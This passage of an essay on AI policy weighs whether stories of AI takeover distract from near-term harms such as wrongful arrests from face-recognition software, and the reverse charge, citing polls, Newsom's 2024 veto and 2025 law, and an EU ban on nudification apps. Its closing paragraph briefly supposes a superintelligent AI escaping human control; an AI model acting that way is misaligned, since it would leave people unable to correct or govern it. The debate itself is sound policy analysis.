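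Takeover stories could plausibly draw attention away from the people responsible for near-term harms. When police arrest the wrong person because of face-recognition software, somebody sold the software, somebody bought it and an officer trusted it. A reader used to stories about machines with their own plans may conclude that the AI got it wrong and not consider what those people did.

But warnings can also increase a company's responsibility. An executive who has publicly said that a product might kill people can't easily claim later not to have known it was dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues think that deliberately frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to want more of it. In the polls from September 2026, most Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies and wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards, which fits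 that argument better than it fits Bender's account.

Those polls didn't cover blame for any particular harm, and neither did Hoes and Gilardi's ratings. Researchers could test whether takeover stories affect whom people blame by giving some people a takeover story and others an unrelated one, then describing a wrongful arrest to everyone and asking who should pay the compensation.

### The reverse charge

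People who fear a takeover can make the reverse accusation, that attention to present harms delays preparation for something much worse. They have one good example from 2024, when Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk but signed the deepfake bills at around the same time. He argued that by focusing on the largest models, the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous.

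Concern about other risks was at least one of Newsom's stated reasons for that veto, but he also said that the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation, which may have mattered more to him. The delay was short in any case, since in September 2025 he signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The evidence that attention to near-term harms draws concern away from takeover is otherwise no better than the evidence that takeover stories draw attention from near-term harms. Only 38 federal documents covered AI pursuing its own goals, which may be because officials were busy with privacy and fraud or because most of them thought the idea far-fetched. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included a group that read only about near-term harms, so their data could show whether such headlines make people less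 concerned about extinction.

The two charges differ in that legislators can respond to a near-term harm after it happens, but there might be nobody able to legislate if a superintelligent AI escaped human control. The EU banned nudification apps within a year of the Grok scandal, which was too late for the people in the pictures but protects others.
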